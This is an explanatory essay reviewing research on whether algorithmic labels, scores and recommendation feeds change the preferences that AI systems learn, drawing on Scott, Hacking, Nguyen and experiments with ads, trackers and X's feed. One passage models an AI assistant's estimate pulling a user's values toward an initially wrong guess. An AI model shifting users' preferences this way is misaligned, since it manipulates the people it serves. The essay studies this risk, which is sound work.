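# How being measured by algorithms changes the preferences that AI systems try to learn

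## What it means to be legible to an algorithm, and how preferences are learned

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour, so that software can act on it. Streaming services, shops, map apps and the companies that train chatbots all do it. To learn what a person wants, a system needs a description of the person and of the options, made up of whatever it can record, such as the label "runner", a step count or an inferred interest in jazz. Such a label, score or feature is called a measured category. People often see the categories that a system applies to them, and if they respond by wanting different things, the preferences that the system learns are partly a result of the learning process.

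A hypothetical running app records pace, which a phone can calculate from position and time, but not the scenery or who came along. It shows users a pace score after each run, and it learns which routes they like from the ones they choose so that it can suggest similar ones. A user who at first likes running in a hilly wood might, three months later, nearly always run along a flat canal. Perhaps the app kept suggesting the canal and the user grew to like the water. In that case, an algorithm has changed a preference, but the user has not adopted a category that the app measures. Or perhaps the user has come to want a high pace score, which is easier to get on the canal. The log of routes would look the same in both cases. Evidence that algorithms change what people want is therefore not enough to show that people adopt the specific categories by which a system measures them, though writers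 on the subject often merge the two claims.

### Legibility

Something is legible when it can be described in the categories and numbers that a system can record and act on. The term comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who studied how governments came to know their populations. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes a premodern state that knew little about its subjects' wealth, land, harvests or even identity. To learn more, officials took local customs that no outsider could follow, such as those of land tenure and naming, and imposed on them a "standard grid" that a central office could record and monitor.

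Scott's later essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), written for Cato Unbound, gives an everyday example. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road. People in Guilford call the same road the Durham Road, and people in several other towns use that name for their own roads to Durham. These names work for locals, but an ambulance dispatcher needs "Route 77". Scott grants that this kind of simplification is useful.

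Measurement becomes a problem when it changes the thing being measured. For more than a century, the French state taxed houses by their doors and windows, because the number of openings was a reasonable guide to the size of the house and an assessor could count them from outside. Peasants then built and rebuilt their homes with as few openings as possible, which did lasting harm to their health. They still wanted a lower tax bill, and need not have come to like dark rooms. This is strategic signalling, which means acting to influence what a system infers without any change in what one wants.

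Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony first reduced the forest to its yield of saleable timber, then replanted it to make that yield easier to count, with a single species, all of one age, in straight rows. Yields held steady for nearly a century before the soil ran down and disease and storms damaged the forest. Trees cannot respond to being categorized, so the foresters did all the reshaping. An app that only suggests routes with good pace data similarly reshapes a runner's surroundings, whatever the runner thinks of the score. Scott argues in the Cato Unbound essay that large firms simplify as drastically as governments do, with the added condition that the simplification must be profitable.

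### The looping effect

Scott's cases concern houses, forests and records, and offer little evidence about whether a category can change how people understand themselves. The usual source on that question is the philosopher Ian Hacking. In his looping effect, a classification changes the people classified, who in turn change what the classification describes. In his London Review of Books essay *Making Up People*, Hacking traces this process through multiple personality, a diagnosis that a few psychiatrists began to make around 1970.

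The psychiatrists gave unhappy patients a diagnosis and described its symptoms, which included having two or three personalities. Patients developed the expected symptoms and then stranger ones, and within a decade the mean number of personalities was 17. The profession then added having many personalities to the standard symptoms, and therapists made a practice of drawing out more of them. Patients who heard that the cause was childhood abuse recovered memories of it. New patients responded to the revised diagnosis, and the cycle repeated. Clinics, annual meetings, weekend courses for therapists and television talk shows helped spread the expectations. *Making Up a Mimic* (Fellows, 2023) adds that films did too. After a film about a patient with three personalities, most newly diagnosed patients had three, and after a book and a film about a patient with sixteen, the average jumped to sixteen.

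Hacking claims that nobody in 1955 understood their own life as that of a "multiple", or dealt with family and employers as one, but that by 1985 some people did. He does not conclude that the condition was fake, and he thinks it is pointless to argue over whether it "really" existed in 1955. People do not always conform to their label, either. Physicians controlled the category "homosexual" from the late nineteenth century until gay liberation took it away from them and changed what it meant.

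Fellows worries that AI assistants slow this sort of resistance, because software can label people but can't argue with them about the label. This is a philosophical argument, without measurements to support it. A recommender that refits its model every night revises its categories far faster than any diagnostic manual, though nobody has to listen to objections when it does.

The main criticism of Hacking concerns how often loops happen. *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People* (Tsou, 2025) accepts Hacking's case of multiple personality but rejects his generalisation from it. Tsou argues that classifications of people don't need constant revision just because people react to being classified. A diagnosis of depression will change how a person feels and behaves, but the criteria for depression may stay the same. A looping effect occurs only if the label changes a significant number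 of people in the same direction, and by enough that its meaning no longer fits them. Tsou calls people's reaction to being classified "classificatory feedback" and thinks it is nearly universal, whereas looping effects are much rarer and have to be shown case by case. Tsou's clearest examples of stable labels are those for conditions with a biological basis. Infants with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria, for example, do well on a diet low in phenylalanine, whatever anyone thinks of the diagnosis.

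Tsou seems to be right about this, but only part of the criticism applies to software. A pace score or an inferred interest in jazz has no underlying biological mechanism, such as an enzyme, to keep it stable, so Tsou's best reason for expecting stability is missing. Anyone who claims there is a loop in a recommender still has to show that users changed, that many of them changed in a common direction, and that the category came to describe something different as a result. Stories about users who noticed their label are only a start toward showing this.

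Fourcade and Johns (2020), in *Loops, ladders and links*, apply the idea to social media. Machine learning needs a steady supply of behavioural data, so platforms reward people for providing it, and users learn to make themselves "learnable". A stroll, for example, becomes a way to add to a step count. Snapchat shows people a ranking of their friendships, based mostly on how often they interact online. More generally, Fourcade and Johns distinguish ordinal categories, which rank people along a scale, as Uber's ratings do, from nominal categories, which group people by likeness, as a recommender does when it looks for users with similar taste.

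Their article argues from examples and social theory, and does not track whether anyone's wants changed. Many of its examples resemble the window tax as much as multiple personality. Someone who posts on a schedule to stay visible, or who pays Tinder $1.99 for half an hour near the top of the queue, may want exactly what they wanted before they joined.

Value capture, a related idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, concerns wants directly. It happens when a person or group takes on a value from outside, typically a metric, without adapting it to their own circumstances. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes two holidaymakers who turned down the opera because it would add too few steps to their Fitbit counts. Nguyen excludes people who use a step count as a rough guide and keep checking it against what they care about.

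### How a system learns preferences

People find it hard to put a consistent number on how much they like something, and much easier to say which of two things they like better. The dominant method for turning such comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score $u$ and sets the probability that a person picks A over B at

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(u_A-u_B))}$$

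Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, $\exp(-1)$ is about 0.37, and the probability that people choose A over B is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the gap affects the probability. Learning uses the formula in reverse, so if people chose A over B 73 times in 100, the scores should differ by about 1.

This model makes stronger assumptions than it appears to. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A has to beat C 88% of the time. If people actually pick A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences run in a consistent order, a single number captures them, only the difference between scores matters, and the judgments are independent. Real data often violate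 these assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) in effect defends the model as a local approximation to something messier, rather than a claim that human values are literally single numbers.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the conditions fail, training finds the scores whose predictions lie closest to the actual frequencies of choice, with each pair of options weighted by how often it appears in the data. That weighting matters wherever the system itself decides what people compare. They also point out that the standard statistical results for the model assume that true scores exist. The fitting procedure doesn't check this, and will produce scores even from comparisons that people made at random.

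Chatbots need a further step, because nobody can score every possible answer one at a time. Developers collect prompts, each paired with an answer that a human judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. They use this data to train a reward model, a neural network that scores any answer to any prompt by how much people are predicted to prefer it. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the preferred answer one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scored the preferred answer one point lower. Developers then adjust the chatbot, usually by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so that its answers earn high scores.

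*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating the judges' labels as ground truth. People produce them under instructions and time pressure, and a judge may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The standard check is to test how well the reward model predicts comparisons that the developers kept out of training. This detects a badly fitted model, but it will not detect a change in the people if those comparisons come from the same judges in the same week.

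Often nobody asks people to compare options, so the system has only their behaviour to learn from. Inverse reinforcement learning formalises this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A driver who takes a road ten minutes slower than the motorway every morning presumably dislikes motorways or likes something along the road, but the behaviour alone is not enough to tell which. It is even consistent with a reward of zero for everything, since then no route is worse than any other. Practitioners therefore add an assumption about how people choose, commonly that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value to the person. With two options, that assumption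 gives the Bradley–Terry formula again.

Recommenders make the same inference less formally. A feed or a shop logs what each user clicked, watched or bought, trains a model to predict the next click or the next minute of watching, and puts the items with the highest predictions at the top. It uses clicks as a proxy for preferences, but users choose from a list that the system composed, and they may click out of boredom or irritation. Fourcade and Johns note that even a week without the device gives the platform more data points.

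### Three assumptions inside "fixed"

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the usual aim of alignment as shrinking the gap between people's true preferences and a learned model of them. This aim relies on the fixed-preference assumption, which holds that what a person wants exists before the system measures it and that the system does not change it. In practice, it also relies on people reporting their preferences without regard to how the system will use their responses. Any of these three conditions can fail while the others hold.

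A large body of psychological research challenges the idea that preferences exist before they are measured. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews this research, starting with Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein's work on constructed preferences, the idea that people often form a preference on the spot when asked for one. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, though the probabilities were identical. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. After choosing, they tend to value the chosen option more than before, mostly when they had no strong or certain view to begin with.

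Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference influences how it forms. That goes somewhat further than the framing experiments do, since wording can sway an answer without a lasting effect. The finding about choice is more worrying for a system that learns preferences, but it also suggests a limit, because firm preferences change less. A new user of the running app who has tried neither the wood nor the canal has no preference between them for the app to discover, while someone who has run in the wood every Sunday for ten years very likely does.

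Preferences change all the time for reasons unrelated to the system. Kanwal and Tran list age, hunger, scarcity and an approaching deadline among the causes, and a runner whose knees begin to ache will come to prefer flat ground without an app's influence. The assumption that the system leaves preferences alone allows for these changes. It rules out only induced preference change, which is a change in what a person wants that would not have happened without the system.

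A simplified version of the model that Tomašev and colleagues built shows why a shift in a user's values can go unnoticed. At each step, an assistant moves its estimate of the user's values some fraction of the way towards the user's actual values, and those values move some fraction of the way towards the estimate. The full model adds social influence, learning from the surroundings and random exploration, which are left out here. Suppose the user starts at 1 and the estimate at 0, and at each step the assistant closes half the gap and the user a fifth of it. After one step the user is at 0.8 and the estimate at 0.5, and the two finally meet at about 0.71. The assistant's error is then zero, but the user has moved more than a quarter of the way towards an initially wrong guess. The fractions are only illustrative, and the model assumes that the estimate pulls on the user, so experiments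 are needed to measure how strong that pull is in real life.

People's behaviour is no longer a plain report of their preferences when they know, or suspect, that a system is watching. Someone who enjoys a trashy video may scroll past it to avoid being shown more. In the running app, a user who still loves the wood may log canal runs because friends can see the pace score. The app will record a growing taste for canals, just as it will for a user who had no view until the app asked, or one who has learned to care about pace because of the score. These users would differ if the app stopped displaying the score. The user who was only signalling could go back to the wood straight away, the one who had learned to care about pace might well stay on the canal, and the one who began without a view would have no earlier preference to go back to.

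## Judging the evidence on labels and self-tracking

To find out whether people adopt the categories a system uses to measure them, researchers have to separate the effect of the category from everything else the system does. One good way is to give everyone the same thing to look at or do, and vary only whether they believe a system has classified or counted them. Psychologists and marketing researchers have done this with advertisements, emotion detectors and pedometers. They measured how people described themselves, how much of an activity they did or how much they enjoyed it, usually within minutes. A lasting change in what people want would probably affect all three measures, but any of them can also change when no lasting change in preferences has occurred.

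### Advertisements as labels

Behavioural targeting means choosing ads for people based on what they have searched for, read or bought. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) proposed that people who know an advertiser has picked an ad this way will treat it as a remark about themselves. Someone who sees an ad for hiking boots, for example, may conclude that the advertiser thinks of them as outdoorsy. The researchers tested this idea in four experiments.

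In the first study, 188 college students spent ten minutes online, planning a trip and then browsing as they liked. They then all saw the same ad for an invented restaurant, Eatery 21, which promised "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the ad was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), students in the browsing group were more likely to say the ad suggested they had sophisticated tastes in food. They were also more willing to buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. MediaPost's *Self-Perception May Be Stronger Than Relevance When Targeting Ads* gives their average willingness to buy as 4.18 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.39 for the demographic group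 and 3.56 for the students who had no explanation.

The students' browsing did not actually influence the ad, so the groups differed only in the reason they were given for seeing it. A recommender can change tastes by showing people more of something, but here every group had the same exposure, so the experiment is a fair test of whether a category can have an effect by itself. It is a weaker test of self-perception, because the students reported what the ad implied about them, which they could have disagreed with.

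The second experiment measured self-perception directly. Its 197 participants saw an ad for a Movado watch, again presented as sophisticated, and rated their own sophistication. Those who believed the ad was aimed at them averaged 5.15, compared with 4.36 for those who believed it was not. A group that rated themselves before seeing any ad averaged 4.54. The label therefore seems to have raised self-ratings by about 0.6 points.

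The third experiment used an ad for an environmentally friendly speaker. People who thought their past behaviour had prompted the ad described themselves as greener, and the effect extended beyond the product to an environmental charity. The university's account describes them as more likely to donate, but *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, the researchers' article for The Conversation, describes them as more interested in donating. The more cautious wording is safer to rely on, because interest in donating is another self-report rather than evidence that people would give money.

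The fourth experiment tested whether a label has to fit a person to have an effect. Oetting's *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves* describes an ad that presented hot chocolate as either an outdoor or an indoor drink. The outdoor version had no effect on people uninterested in outdoor activities. Summers and colleagues also report that an ad correctly aimed at someone who dislikes the outdoors can make that person feel even less outdoorsy. The labels seem to have strengthened people's existing leanings, in either direction, and done little to create new ones.

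The effect therefore occurs only when people know that the ad reflects their own behaviour and the label fits something already true of them. Ordinary web advertising rarely meets the first condition. The industry marks targeted ads with a small blue triangle, the AdChoices icon, but Oetting cites a 2015 report that fewer than one person in ten knew what it meant (another survey put awareness at 37%). Running apps and video feeds meet the condition every day when they tell users that something was chosen because of their history.

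The need for a plausible label also makes it possible that the label changed what people believed rather than what they wanted. If a system tracks someone's browsing and labels them as having refined tastes, it is fairly reasonable for them to think their tastes are a little more refined than they had assumed, and to expect to like Eatery 21. They may still want the same thing as before, a good dinner, but believe they have learned something about themselves and the restaurant. The charity result is harder to explain this way, although the label may simply have reminded people who already cared about the environment of that concern.

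The experiments cannot rule out that the effect of a reminder faded by the evening. Petro (2020), in *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, points out that studies in this field usually measure the "working self-concept", meaning whatever a person's situation has brought to mind about themselves. Psychologists distinguish this from a more stable core self-concept. A looping effect of the kind Hacking described would require a change closer to the core, or a label repeated so often that its temporary effect never wears off. Petro suggests that frequent exposure could make a self-view come to mind more easily, but did not test this.

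### Labels that people would rather not have

People easily accept compliments such as "sophisticated" and "green", but software also infers that people are unfit, in debt or worried about their skin. Petro tested an unflattering label on students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who believed that a new advertising system was analysing their Instagram data. In fact, Petro deleted the data on arrival. Except for a control group that saw no ads, the students saw an ad for an app that sells fitness classes. One version was an invitation to keep up their workouts in quarantine, and the other included the line "being at home all day is no excuse to be lazy". Some students heard that the system had matched the ad to them, and others heard that it had failed to read their data and was showing ads at random.

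The students then rated their own appearance on a four-point scale. Among those who saw the insulting ad, the average was 2.01 if they had heard that it was personalised and 2.62 if they had heard that it was random. The gap was large and statistically significant. Among those who saw the flattering ad, the averages were almost the same, at 2.37 and 2.30.

Petro counts this as partial support for the idea that people absorb unfavourable labels, but the control group's results give reason for doubt. Students who saw no ads averaged 2.35, and none of the four groups who saw ads differed significantly from them. The personalised-insult group scored 0.34 below the control group and the random-insult group scored 0.27 above it, so nearly half of the gap between the two arose because students shown a random insult felt better about their looks than students shown no ads. Each group had only about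 24 students, and differences of this size could easily be noise.

Another problem is that students who heard that the insulting ad was personalised did not see it as any more personal than those who heard that it was random. Petro suggests that people may protect their self-esteem by treating an unflattering ad as a malfunction. If so, it is hard to explain why the same students would rate their appearance lower. The sample may also have been unusual, since only 145 of the 298 students in the first stage agreed to share their Instagram data. People who won't share data with a system may well be the most inclined to reject how it classifies them.

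The experiment is therefore weak evidence that unflattering labels affect people. It also slightly weakens the finding on flattering labels, because the favourable ad was the condition most like those of Summers and colleagues and had no detectable effect. This is not a failed replication, however, since the product, measure and sample were all different, and an ad for fitness classes is a rather indirect comment on a person's looks.

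Petro also reviews earlier work that suggests the opposite. In a 2018 study by French, women received a career recommendation that they believed an algorithm had based on their whole Facebook history. It influenced how they saw themselves, more strongly among those who thought it reflected something about them and less among those who attributed it to the system or to chance. In experiments by Walther and colleagues, and later by Carr and Hayes, participants presented themselves as having some trait, such as extraversion, and then received feedback that confirmed it. Their view of themselves shifted somewhat towards the trait, whether the feedback came from a person or a computer. These results suggest that people respond to a label from a machine much as they do to one from a person, and that software matters mainly because it produces so many labels.

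### Being told how one feels

Emotion should be hard to label from outside, since most people would say they know their own feelings better than any gadget does. Hollis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On Being Told How We Feel*, using 64 participants and a sensor for electrodermal activity, the small changes in how well skin conducts electricity as a person sweats. The signal roughly indicates how aroused someone is, but not whether the arousal is pleasant. The researchers could therefore describe the same kind of reading to one group as a sign of being "alert and engaged" and to another as a sign of being "stressed". A third group saw readings without a description.

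The descriptions significantly changed the emotions people reported. Participants could test the device but still deferred to it, and some overrode their own judgment because they believed it had information about their emotions that they lacked. In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected such devices to measure their emotional experience objectively.

This experiment measured how people described themselves during a session with a sensor, and a feeling that lasts an afternoon is very different from a preference. But many systems that learn preferences rely on people's reports of how they feel. If an app tells a runner that they seem to be enjoying a canal route and then asks them to rate it, the rating partly reflects what the app told them. The system would then learn the wrong preference even if the runner's tastes never changed.

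People will defer even to a device that measures nothing. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three emotional events from the past three days while an "E-meter" appeared to judge how positive their writing was. The meter moved at random after each word of more than four letters, with a slight drift up or down. Their median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

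Several participants tried to catch the meter out by typing cheerful words and watching the needle, and the result reassured them. When a reading didn't match their own view, participants explained the mismatch away. One decided that they had not given the meter enough information. Another had written fairly neutral paragraphs and got a more negative reading, but explained that the week really had been hard, as if the meter could detect feelings that were not in the text. Springer and colleagues call the study a small pilot, and the first four participants came from their own contacts and helped to debug the system. The researchers measured trust in the meter but did not check whether anyone felt differently afterwards.

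The same paper discusses KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Users could correct its description of them but hesitated to, even when they disagreed with it. "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am," one said. A lack of corrections is therefore not a reliable sign that a profile is accurate. In the data, a wrong label that nobody challenges looks the same as a right one, whether or not the person has come to believe it.

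People do not always defer to an algorithm's label, however. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, built a working E-meter and trained it on 6,249 diary entries by 164 people who had rated their own moods. Its estimates differed from the writers' own ratings by an average of about 16 points out of 100. One version showed only the overall reading, and another also coloured each word according to the emotion that the model associated with it. Seeing the coloured words made some users think the meter was more accurate and others think it was less accurate. Users who had no idea how it worked found the colours helpful, while those who already had a theory that seemed to work began to notice flaws. The study examined how accurate users thought the meter was, not how they saw themselves, but it suggests that people question a label more readily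 when they can see the crude evidence behind it.

### What people say about their profiles

Interviews and similar qualitative studies, two of which Petro describes, give a fuller picture of how people interpret the categories that a platform assigns them. Hautea and colleagues (2020) had people look at the interests that Google or Facebook had inferred about them for advertising. When an inference was surprising, people often assumed something they had done online must have caused it, even if they couldn't remember what. Eslami and colleagues (2018) found that many participants looked for reasons to justify a mistaken interest instead of concluding that the algorithm was wrong. Participants were content with a mistake that credited them with a quality they would be proud to have, but unflattering mistakes annoyed them.

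These findings fit the experiments fairly well. People look for a connection between a label and their own past, and almost any label will fit some part of a long enough history, so the plausibility requirement in Summers and colleagues' work is easier to meet than it sounds. Someone who walks occasionally may decide, after being labeled "outdoorsy", that the description was right all along.

Interviews can show that some people read a feed or a profile as a description of themselves, which is a necessary step in the process Hacking described, but they can't show that the label changed anyone. Suppose a TikTok user tells an interviewer that the app's feed revealed an interest in pottery they never knew they had. The feed may have created the interest or detected one that was already forming, or the user may have watched one pottery video out of boredom and built a story around the fifty that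 followed. The user can't tell which of these happened by looking inward, and the interviewer has no record of what the user wanted before and no similar person who used a different feed to compare them with. People who agree to talk about algorithms and identity are also likely to find the subject interesting. Interviews can still suggest which changes an experiment should look for.

### Counting shapes, steps and pages

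A count of how much someone has done seems more innocent than a label for what kind of person they are. Jordan Etkin's *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016) reports six experiments on what happens when people see a running count of something they do for pleasure. The Fuqua School of Business's *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier* summarises them.

In the first study, 105 students coloured in simple shapes for ten minutes. Those who heard a running count of their finished shapes completed more, but they enjoyed the task less and coloured less creatively than those who heard no count.

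Etkin then ran an experiment on walking with 95 students. One group could choose to wear a pedometer for a day, and all but four did. Etkin told them to check it regularly. The other group wore pedometers with the display taped shut and believed they were testing the device's comfort. Those who could see their step counts walked farther and enjoyed walking less.

The instruction to keep checking might have made the walk feel like an assignment, so Etkin ran a version with 100 participants in which some people were free to ignore the display. Of these, 71% said they had checked it regularly anyway. As before, participants who could see their steps walked farther but enjoyed it less. Walking felt more like a chore to them, and by the evening they reported being less happy and satisfied than the others.

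The other three experiments used reading, and they help to explain why this happens. Etkin had 310 people read for eight minutes, some with a count of the pages they had read. Before they began, Etkin told some participants that reading was fun and others that it was useful and educational, and told the rest neither. The page count made reading feel more like work and less enjoyable, except among people who already thought of it as useful. In another version, with 236 people, some participants had to remember an eight-digit number as they read. They read less but enjoyed it just as much, so distraction does not explain the loss of enjoyment. Etkin argues that a count draws attention to output, which makes an enjoyable activity feel like work.

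Two of the reading experiments also measured later reading. In one, the 236 participants read for another two minutes without a count, and those who had seen page numbers earlier read less than those who had not. In the final experiment, 66 people read for eight minutes, and half could check their progress by moving the cursor to a corner of the screen. Those who could check read more pages than the others, but were less likely to keep reading when given the choice.

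When a step counter's display is on, it records more walking, but the user enjoys walking less. A system that treats walking as evidence of liking to walk will wrongly conclude that the user likes it more, and collecting more behavioural data would only make it more confident in that conclusion. Ranking activities by enjoyment would instead move walking down the list.

It is less clear whether Etkin's participants came to value the number of steps or pages itself, as value capture in Nguyen's sense would require. Someone who had begun to read for the page count would have less reason to continue once the count disappeared, which fits the results. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that people never cared about the number but enjoyed reading less because of it. They may also have been tired, or had enough of reading, because they had just read more pages than everyone else. A better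 test, which none of the six experiments included, would offer people a choice between a pleasant walk with few steps and a dull one with many, and see whether wearing a counter made them more likely to choose the dull one.

The follow-up was also very short. The pedometer studies lasted a day, and the longest measurement of behaviour after the counting stopped covered a couple of minutes of reading. That is enough to show that a count can change enjoyment and persistence for a while, but it is weak evidence about someone who has worn a tracker for three years. That person may have stopped noticing it or may have reorganised their weekends around it.

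### When counting makes things more enjoyable

No other team appears to have repeated Etkin's experiments using the same procedure. The closest later work, *Self-tracking in effortful activities* (2020) by Jin, Halvari and colleagues, changes the task. They noted that colouring simple shapes takes hardly any effort, so a count of finished shapes gives people no reason to feel proud. They argued that a count of solved problems, however, can show people that they are good at something difficult, and that feeling competent makes an activity more enjoyable.

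Jin and colleagues ran three experiments online. In the first, 222 American adults solved riddles for six minutes, with or without feedback on their progress. Across the experiments, tracking raised women's sense of competence, enjoyment and energy more than it raised men's. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that women tend to underestimate their abilities and so learn more from a good result. When they first led women to overestimate their abilities, the benefit shrank, which supports this explanation.

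The finding concerns a difference between women and men, so it does not show that tracking improves every difficult activity for everyone. It is also consistent with Etkin's results, in which the harm disappeared among people who thought of reading as useful. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that the effect of a count depends on what the activity is for. For example, a pace score could spoil a Sunday run in the woods but encourage the same runner on a hill session in training for a race. A system that assumed tracking has the same effect on all users, or even on all of one user's runs, would often be wrong.

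These experiments, like Etkin's, measured how people felt about a task they had just done. If people enjoyed six minutes of riddles more, that does not show that they now want to solve riddles or have come to value the number they solve.

### False scores

The effect of seeing an accurate score is hard to study because the score varies with the behaviour it measures. A person who sees a high step count has usually walked a lot, so a good mood in the evening might come from the number or from the walk. Researchers can separate the two effects by showing people an incorrect number.

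*Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets* describes a randomised trial of this sort, with a design closer to ordinary life than a laboratory task. For five weeks, 162 adults wore an Apple Watch, which gave them no step count during the first week. After that, one group saw the true count, one saw a count 40% too low and one saw a count 40% too high. A person who walked 8,000 steps would therefore have seen 8,000, 4,800 or 11,200. A fourth group saw the true count and also took an online course that taught them to think more positively about how active they already were. None of the participants knew which group they were in.

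The researchers measured outcomes that included people's beliefs about whether they were active enough, their mood, their behaviour and their health. These are sensible outcomes for a health trial, but they leave out what people want. A wearer who sees 4,800 steps may feel lazy and go for another walk to be healthy, acting on a false belief to satisfy a desire they already had. To detect value capture, the researchers would also have needed to ask wearers whether they had started to care about the count for its own sake, and then to take the count away.

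Sleep trackers offer another way to run the test, because people are asleep during what the device scores and can hardly contradict it. The pilot study *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* gave healthy sleepers false feedback that they had slept poorly. It found no effect on how active their minds were at bedtime or how continuous they felt their sleep was. A pilot is usually too small to exclude a modest effect, so this result mainly counts against the idea that a bad score reliably makes people anxious. Healthy sleepers may have had no existing worry for the score to confirm, just as people who stayed indoors had no existing habit for the outdoor ad to confirm, but this is only a guess.

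People with insomnia may respond differently. *Does changing perceptions of sleep by incorporating sleep wearables improve insomnia?*, the protocol for a randomised trial, cites earlier research in which different kinds of sleep feedback led to different symptoms. The protocol also raises the possibility that devices which compare users with the general population could encourage orthosomnia, a perfectionistic pursuit of ideal sleep. Orthosomnia resembles value capture more closely than anything in the experiments on reading and walking, because the sleeper may chase a score at the expense of rest. But a plausible description of how some patients behave does not establish how often trackers cause orthosomnia, and people who already worry about their sleep are the most likely to buy a tracker.

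### Who chooses to be measured

That last difficulty affects almost any comparison between people who track themselves and people who don't. In *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024) studied which behaviours people want to quantify. They used surveys, web data and experiments, with 8,101 observations or participants in total. People preferred to quantify behaviours that they considered important, could control and did not regard as especially private.

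A survey might find that runners who track their pace care more about pace than other runners do, even if tracking had no effect on anyone. The runners who track may have bought the watch because they already cared. A company that looked only at its own customers would see the same pattern and could easily take credit or blame for it. Random assignment avoids this problem, so the short experiments deserve more weight than their length might suggest.

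Following the same people over time also helps, but it isn't enough by itself. In a dissertation at the London School of Economics, Smirnova used diaries to study people who track themselves, and argues that tracking shapes their sense of self in complex ways rather than just giving them extra information. A diary kept as events happen relies less on memory than an interview months later, and it can record when a number began to matter to someone. But a diarist who takes up running, buys a watch and comes to care about pace might have come to care about it without the watch. To know how much the watch contributed, a researcher would also need to study similar runners who never had one, and ask both groups what they wanted at the start and again long after the novelty had worn off.

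## Judging the evidence on recommendation feeds

People scrolling through a recommendation feed seldom see the categories behind it, unlike people wearing a step counter, who can see what it measures. The feed mostly changes which posts, videos or songs they come across. If a user's clicks change after a month, the user may want or believe different things, or may have had a different list to choose from. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to assign feeds at random and measure something other than clicks.

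### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence that a working feed can change opinions comes from X, formerly Twitter. In 2023 its users could choose between two feeds. "For you" used an algorithm to reorder posts and add some from accounts the user didn't follow, while "Following" showed only posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They worked without X's cooperation. Of the 4,965 active US users who completed the final survey, about 85% said they had kept to their feed always or most of the time.

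The study was effectively two experiments. About three quarters of the participants already used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, so the study tested the effect of switching it off for them and of switching it on for the rest, who had been using the chronological feed.

Switching to the algorithmic feed made participants' views more conservative than those of participants who stayed on the chronological one. Those who switched were more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the gap was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th.

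Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts some participants would see on each feed. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts on the algorithmic feed and 22% on the chronological one. News outlets wrote 11% of the posts on the algorithmic feed and 27% on the chronological one. People new to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. An account stays on a user's list until the user removes it, so its posts appear in the chronological feed too.

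By the end of the seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these newcomers' chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Going back to "Following" would therefore not have restored the feed they started with. Similarly, a user of the running app who joined a canal running club through it would still be a member after deleting the app.

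The raw averages fit this explanation. The researchers classified 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed as hostile to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 41% of those who moved to the algorithmic feed. Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, the figure was 41% for those who kept it and 40% for those who gave it up. After seven weeks, newcomers to the algorithmic feed seem to have caught up with its established users, while established users who left it had not returned to the lower level. This comparison is only suggestive, because people had chosen their own starting feeds.

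The main weakness is that the positive result comes from the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed. They had chosen to change the default, and they were on average slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not rule out unmeasured differences, such as a desire for control. It isn't obvious which way such a difference would bias the results.

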